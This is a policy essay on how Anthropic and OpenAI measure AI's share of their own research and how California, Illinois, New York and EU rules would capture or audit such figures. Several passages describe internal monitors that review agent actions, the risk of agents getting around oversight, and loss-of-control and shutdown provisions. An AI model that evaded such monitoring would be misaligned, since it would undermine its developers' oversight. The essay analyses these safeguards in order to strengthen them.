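The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work and either led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic found no work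 at AL5.

Anthropic got these ratings by having its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. For example, a message saying that Claude fixed a bug might leave out the hour an engineer spent correcting the fix. The messages stay inside the company, so readers cannot re-rate any of the tasks.

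The percentage also depends on whether the company counts tasks or hours. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks in a month and Claude leads 26 of them. If those 26 took half an hour each and the other 74 took eight hours each, Claude led 26% of the tasks but only about 2% of the hours.

The share of the work Claude led also doesn't measure the speed of research. If that work took no human time and everything else went at its old pace, staff would need 74% of the time they needed before, which would make research about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which Claude only collaborated.

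### How much faster the research is going

Anthropic tracks speed separately because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, sets a threshold for automated AI research. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, however, it did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

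The newest figure comes from outside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, dated 5 November 2026, relies partly on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

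The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. That share matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns only the acceleration that AI causes. A rate of 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would therefore raise the rate to about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4, well above a doubling.

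People can therefore accept METR's data and still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the assessment, thought it had. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy (the full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

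The benchmark figure may be too high or too low. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. Staff who answered informal Slack polls put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, but METR treated that as very weak evidence.

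### Whether either figure is an assessment of catastrophic risk

SB 53 requires companies to summarize only their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The 26% figure does not appear to be such an assessment, because it measures who did the work rather than the risk of deaths, damage or loss of control. It could double without making any of the harms listed in the statute more likely.

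The acceleration finding is closer to an assessment of catastrophic risk, because Anthropic compares it with a danger threshold. In a February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research "in any domain", according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Those domains would include biology, and expert-level help in making a biological weapon is on SB 53's list. Such an analysis seems to be at least partly an assessment of catastrophic risk, although Anthropic could answer that it was using the phrase more loosely than the statute does.

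Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework does not list automated research among its risks, and the acceleration threshold is in the company's separate voluntary policy. But if Anthropic relied on the pace of automation to judge how soon its models might escape human control, that figure would still be part of its loss-of-control assessment, and a summary that left it out would be incomplete.

Other numbers in the September post fit the California duty better than the 26% does. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 20,000 out of more than a billion. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. A developer that concluded from such monitoring that its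 agents could not get around oversight would have made the kind of assessment that subdivision (d) describes.

### What each regulator would receive

Anthropic could meet the SB 53 duty with one sentence saying that it had assessed the risk from automated research and found it very low. It would not have to give the 26% or 1.7 figures or explain how it obtained them.

Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and two default filing dates fell in between, at the start of April and the start of July. If Anthropic had tracked this share and included it in its summaries, Cal OES could have seen the increase before the public did. Otherwise, the agency learned about it from a blog post. On the same schedule, the next summary after METR's assessment is due around the start of January 2027. That summary might have to include Anthropic's promised analysis if the analysis concerns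 catastrophic risk from internal use.

Anthropic could describe Claude's use in AI development in a Model Report without giving the 26% figure. The index is also a poor fit for a Model Report, which describes one model, because the 26% covers everything Anthropic's staff did with Claude.

The case for including the acceleration finding in the report is stronger, because the Code's description of loss of control mentions models that improve other models. Anthropic would have some difficulty arguing that a measurement of how fast AI is improving AI is irrelevant to that risk.

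But the three unreleased models that helped raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 would not need their own Model Reports until they went on the market, and it is an open question whether the Act covers them before then. The AI Office could therefore have complete reports on every Claude model on sale and still have only the 1.7 estimate.

### Who could check the 26%

To check the index properly, an official would need the list of tasks, their ratings, the rating model's instructions and the records it read. She could then ask people to re-rate a random sample. If Anthropic's models had put 52 of 200 tasks at AL4 and the human raters put only 30 there, the share would fall from 26% to 15%.

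Cal OES cannot demand any of this material. California's Attorney General could subpoena it in an investigation, and could question the staff under oath if he sued. The Commission could request the records under Article 91 and access to the rating model under Article 92, so that its officials could repeat the ratings with different instructions. Anthropic could object that an internal measure of productivity is irrelevant to compliance with the Act. The Commission's officials could not interview the researchers to check whether the rating model had correctly interpreted "Claude did it" in a Slack message.

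METR interviewed researchers at Anthropic's invitation. From 12 August to 29 October, it had access to staff, data on training and compute, and benchmark results for unreleased models. It used that access to study acceleration, which is a different question from whether the 26% figure is right. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies it works with give it free access to their models.

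Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but thought the company had "made the right call". His argument is serious, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help everyone trying to speed it up. But the redactions also mean that outsiders cannot repeat the analysis from what METR published. Readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is still an improvement.

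METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which someone with only the public report could not have found out.

### What a summary can hide

METR's earlier review, of the February risk report, shows the kind of evidence that can underlie a reassuring statement. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its other tests had become too easy to be informative. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

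METR obtained the questionnaire and found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and one never directly answered the question. Staff could also see from the survey's title and a statement at the top that the company would use it to help decide whether to rule out a higher safety level, which METR thought might have nudged them towards lower answers.

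METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it wrote that the evidence in the risk report was "inadequate to establish this". It based its view mostly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review under the pilot's terms, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

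A summary to Cal OES could have reported the survey's result accurately without including the questionnaire. An official reading it would have had no reason to suspect that "none" covered anything from 0% to just under 50%. If the EU AI Act applied, the AI Office could at least have demanded the questionnaire and the original answers.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

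According to the post's supporting data, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. These rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

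Whether that counts as an intern depends on OpenAI's definition, which doesn't require a particular success rate or unaided work. If OpenAI had defined an intern as a system that finishes most day-long tasks unaided, its intervention figure would have counted against the claim. The definition also makes it hard to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, because a task done "under human direction" could be at AL3 or AL4 on Epoch's scale.

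These choices also affect the legal answers. Anthropic measured acceleration against a threshold meant to signal danger, so its finding resembles a risk assessment. OpenAI's intern was a research goal, and reaching it is not by itself evidence about catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have something to summarise for Cal OES only if it had also assessed whether the system made a listed harm more likely. OpenAI does warn in the post that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, but a general warning is probably not an assessment.

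OpenAI's Model Report would not have to include the word "intern" or any of these figures. The Commission could ask for the task logs and the classifier's outputs, but OpenAI could raise the same objections as Anthropic. Anyone repeating the measurement would also need the logs, because the post's graphs show only totals and rates. METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic.

OpenAI's post also contains evidence that reporting on one model at a time can miss what a company is doing as a whole. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the reinforcement-learning workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra-class models had lost. A regulator who received reports only on Astra might have concluded that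 OpenAI's research had slowed sharply, when much of it had moved to other models.

### What the companies chose to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI published most of these figures voluntarily. OpenAI wrote that the law should require companies to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI, and that it would keep doing so "even without such a requirement". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules around the same time. The table lists each disclosure beside the nearest legal duty.

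| Disclosure | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 26% | No duty | A description of the model's use in AI development, with no figure |
| Anthropic's acceleration finding | A summary, if the finding is part of an assessment of catastrophic risk | Probably due in the Model Report, if relevant to loss of control |
| Anthropic's monitoring figures | A summary of any internal-use assessment that relies on them | A description of the model's safeguards |
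| METR's assessment | No duty to commission or send it | Doubtful, because it evaluates a company's progress and not one model |
| OpenAI's research intern | No duty | A description of the model's use in AI development, with no figure |

A system card can also serve as SB 53's transparency report. The acceleration finding in the Opus 5.5 card is therefore more closely connected to a legal duty than the 26% figure in a blog post, even though the same company published both in the same month.

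### Whether the law makes these figures costlier to misstate

On one reading, the two laws barely cover this subject. If a large developer automated half its research, published nothing about it, and sent Cal OES one sentence and the AI Office a vague paragraph, it might well have complied with both laws. Anthropic chose to publish the 26% figure and could stop publishing the index at any time.

The other reading starts from SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which applies to a number a company has published if it concerns catastrophic risk. METR's remark about the August risk report shows how a case might begin. METR was judging the evidence, not accusing Anthropic of breaking the law, and the state would still have to overcome a good-faith defence. Anthropic could argue that it left out details to avoid helping competitors go faster. But the Attorney General would know from METR's published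 findings that a private version exists.

In Europe, officials can ask a company about a figure it has published. A company that had advertised 26% would find it hard to tell the AI Office in a formal reply that its models played little part in research, and a misleading reply could lead to a fine.

The first reading describes the duty to disclose more accurately, since almost nothing in either law would have required a company to disclose these figures. The second has some merit, but it applies mostly to companies that understate a danger. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors may welcome the claim that Claude does a quarter of the research. If a company inflated such a figure to impress investors, SB 53 would probably not apply, because the claim would be about productivity. A company that published no figure would risk neither understating a danger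 nor overstating its productivity.

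## Laws and proposals that require outside auditors

METR could examine Anthropic's claims about automated research because Anthropic invited it. SB 53 does not require developers to give any outsider access, and neither does New York's similar law, the RAISE Act. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither makes a company hire an auditor. A state report in November proposed requiring outside checks.

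An audit can check whether a company followed its own rules, or whether what it says about its model is true. Suppose the invented company promises in its framework to test each model on the 40 simulated networks, with one attempt at each. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that staff ran the test and that the score of 30% is below the company's threshold. The company would pass, and she would have no reason to ask about the run with ten attempts, in which the model scored 55%. To find out how dangerous the model is, she would have to question the limit of one attempt and probably test the model herself.

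| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | The developer's compliance | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Models and practices, against standards set by the state |
| Access | The Act has rules on access | Whatever the company grants | "Sufficient" access to models |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | Possibly the state |
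| Who pays | Presumably the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who sees the results | The Act has rules on reporting and publication | The developer | State regulators, without redactions |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Only if legislators act |

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Act requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

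During 2027, Illinois officials will therefore depend on what developers tell them, much as Cal OES does. Developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents to both that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. SB 53 gives developers 15 days and requires them to report only to Cal OES.

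What a compliance audit can uncover depends on the rules the company has to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois act closely tracks SB 53's definitions and structure. If Illinois also copied SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, an auditor would have to decide whether the company had broken that ban. She would need to know whether 30% fairly described the model's ability, not just whether the test matched the framework, and that would lead her to the ten-attempt run.

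Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the duty as auditing frontier models, which suggests that someone will test them. A yearly schedule is better suited to auditing a company than its models, because a developer can release several models between audits, and an auditor might be checking the paperwork for one that the company has already replaced.

The Act also sets requirements for access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results, according to a summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois and California laws cover largely the same companies, so Cal OES could compare the published audit results with the confidential summaries it receives.

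Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts SB 315's audits with laws that rely on developers' own documents, in which it includes parts of the EU AI Act. This slightly understates the EU's use of outside review, since the Code of Practice already requires outside evaluators to test most new frontier models before release.

### New York's reporting duties

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and publish annual reports.

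That department already examines banks and insurers, so its staff should know how to review a company's records, though perhaps not how to test a model. As Morrison Foerster points out, RAISE does not require annual outside audits, so the new office will have no auditor's report to compare with a developer's account.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is stronger against state-written safety standards than against audits like those in Illinois, because an auditor can check a company's conduct against the company's own framework without detailed state rules.

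### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", and SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organization. Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law.

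From 2029, anyone conducting such an audit in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency, according to the statute's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor's report must include the results, the evidence for them, suggested fixes where appropriate, and whether the company followed any internal safety standards within the audit's scope. It must also describe the audit's limits, including material gaps in the auditor's access. If the invented company withheld the logs of its ten-attempt run, and the auditor knew they existed, she would have to disclose that in the report.

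The law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. The state does not automatically receive a copy, and the company does not have to publish one. Officials could still obtain the report, however. The Government Operations Agency can obtain information it needs to investigate a complaint against an auditor, which might include the report. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and the Attorney General could subpoena these records after an incident. This record-keeping requirement may be one of the more useful parts of the law, because the developer cannot edit or delete the auditor's copy.

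Under the independence rules, an auditor cannot check her own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. Ordinary payment for the audit does not count as such an interest. The auditing firm also cannot assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

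The law also protects an auditor's employees if they report the auditing firm for breaking these rules, but this protection does not mention reports about the audited company. An assistant whose boss left out the 55% result she found could report the boss under this provision. If she reported the developer, her protection would be less certain, and she might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

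The full text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) defines verification organizations as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, not just in company controls. They may charge market rates, but their fees cannot depend on the result. Each must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding. The reports do not have to include findings about individual companies.

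SB 813 also states that it does not require anyone to engage a verification organization. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, and its definition of "covered audit" would have included an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as well as a check on legal compliance. The enacted definition kept only the compliance check.

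A company does have one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues it over harm from an AI model, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. The audit could also hurt the company, since the injured person's lawyers would want to cite any fault that the auditor had listed and the company had ignored.

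Newsom brought some deadlines forward in an executive order on 18 September. The Government Operations Agency must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. It must also open the registry in 2027, but Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The criteria are due before any California law requires an audit of a frontier developer.

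### What the November report proposes

The same order asked for recommendations on stronger rules. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with Cal OES and a panel of four outside experts. Two of its ideas, mandatory audits and a way to shut models down, were in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and license verification organizations to turn them into test procedures. Developers would have to give these organizations sufficient access to their models and submit to continuing assessment. The organizations would send state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency.

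Under such a law, the invented company could not rely on its own 50% threshold if the state's standard were stricter. A verifier could give the model ten attempts at each network and report the 55% directly to the state. Random Lengths News reports that testing would continue through training, development and deployment, so it should also cover a model that only the company's staff use. This comes closer to rerunning a developer's test on the state's behalf than any other measure in force or proposed in the three states.

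The state would give developers 48 hours to report a critical safety incident and require them to report more kinds of incidents. If both changes had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's report would have been due by 23 July at the latest, two days after it announced its role. A report written in two days may contain little more than the fact that something went wrong, so the state would also need to require developers to send updates.

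The report would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. That could help the outside testers whom developers hire to attack their safeguards. It would not obviously help an employee who talks to an evaluator, because SB 53 protects disclosures to managers and certain authorities, and the reported change would not add to those recipients. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that claim and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

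Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This should be easier to check than Anthropic's 26%, because servers keep records of which jobs they ran, while the 26% is based on an AI model's reading of internal messages. The state would still have to define what counts as automating AI development. Suppose the invented company has 10,000 chips, of which 500 run agents that write code and 6,000 run experiments those agents designed. It could justify reporting either 5%, by counting only the chips that run the agents, or 65%, by also counting those that run the experiments.

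The proposed limit on automated research has a similar problem. Random Lengths News describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". Anthropic found in August that none of its work met that description, so a cap using that definition would not have affected the company. CalMatters describes the proposal more broadly, as limits on using AI to design AI, which could restrict the daily work of Anthropic's engineers.

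State officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would apply at once, though the company could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it during the challenge. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for companies that refuse to act themselves, and that large developers would have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down.

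This power would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim. It could, however, have stopped OpenAI from running similar tests the following week. Officials would need good information to justify such an order, and Cal OES cannot currently demand any. Without verifiers or faster incident reports, the state might have the authority to stop a model but no evidence to defend that decision in court.

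The proposals are not binding, and by late November there was no bill to carry them out because legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but his statement, as quoted, did not mention auditors. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

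Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. Before joining Anthropic, he helped lead the working group behind SB 53.

### What California could do under the existing law

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, which mostly covers how to implement the existing law. They argue that early choices will shape how California manages AI risks for years, especially choices about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. They also want the state to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

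Sorting incident reports well requires only competent staff, not a new law. More detailed frameworks and more outside evaluation are harder to get, because SB 53 leaves both largely to the developer and Cal OES can only give advice.

The guide's contributors know the subject well, and some have a stake in it. Besides those now at Cal OES and Anthropic, one adviser has since joined OpenAI, and one writer works for Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

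### Whether auditors can be independent

Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has described how evaluators talk about the companies that give them access: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them.

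His testimony is more telling because METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI auditing to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay auditors from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A fund would remove the threat of losing a fee but would not relieve the pressure Saurous described, because a company could still decline to invite a critical auditor back.

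The November report recommends that California consider assigning auditors itself. Combined with a legal right of access, this would deal with both problems, because the company would control neither the fee nor the invitation. The state could send a different verifier each year and revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or skill. Verifiers would depend on the state for work and might start telling officials what they wanted to hear, but that seems a smaller danger than depending on the company whose model they are testing.

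More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluation. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also suggest that several groups examine the same company, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. If one group left out an awkward result, another might publish it.

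Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the move, CNBC reports. Executives of six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company can end such an arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable, so an embedded evaluator may feel the same soft pressure as a visiting one.

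### Skills, security and cost

CNBC describes only a handful of small evaluators, most of them nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was partly that evaluators need a viable way to pay for their work.

The shortage of auditors matters less for the Illinois law than for California's proposals. If the Illinois law covers five or six companies, it requires five or six audits a year, and much of the work is comparing records with promises, which accounting firms already know how to do. Testing every new model throughout its training would require far more people, with much rarer skills. AB 1405's 12-month rule would also keep a developer's recent employees from working on the audits they would understand best.

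The science of testing AI models is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model will behave outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that testing is less reliable for groups of agents than for a single model. An auditor who reran the company's test on 40 networks and got exactly the same result could therefore confirm that the company had reported its test honestly, but still not know what hundreds of agents would do on a real network.

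Each auditor with deep access is another person who could leak or lose confidential information. If three groups each sent ten people, 30 more people would have the same access as the company's safety staff. SB 813 requires the state to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend a verification organization, but by then information may already have been leaked or lost. The rule that auditors keep their evidence for ten years would help investigators, but it would also give thieves more to steal from a small nonprofit's files. Having evaluators work only on the company's premises and machines reduces these risks, but it makes them depend more on the company for what they see.

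The Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that a registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, but it exceeds the low millions that Cal OES expected to spend on SB 53. Registration fees may cover the cost. If 50 auditors split $5 million, each would pay $100,000, which an accounting firm could easily afford but which might lead a small nonprofit not to register.

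The November report proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Taxing audits works against the aim of encouraging them. If audits were compulsory, the surcharge would have little effect on a wealthy developer, though it would give the developer another reason to prefer a short audit.

### Checking the model or the paperwork

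The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because auditing lacked objective standards, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. Its representative warned that a registry without such standards could lead to poor audits and distrust. The complaint was reasonable in 2025, when hearings began, but the state has since promised criteria by May 2027. Those criteria will define who is qualified to audit, which is easier to settle than how many attempts a model should get at each network.

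Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues concluded that when the law requires an assessment, organizations tend to do the minimum needed to comply. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. Bauer-Kahan considers voluntary tests that companies stage to reassure the public the greater risk, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them.

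They could both be right, because a legal minimum can be high or low. An audit would add very little if the auditor only had to confirm that the invented company had a framework and had run a test. To find out whether the company's statements about cyber risk were misleading, the auditor would need access to the logs, the staff and probably the model.

A compliance audit is more useful when the company has made specific commitments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required certain safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have questioned the company about the framework's wording, but a yearly audit might have taken place months after the release.

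A vaguer framework would have given the auditor little to press the company on, so audits of this kind add to a company's existing incentive to promise less. State standards would weaken that incentive by giving the auditor something else to check against, which is a good reason to adopt the November proposals together and not only the parts about incidents and shutdowns. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can see how thorough the work was. This would be easier to do and would improve any of these schemes.
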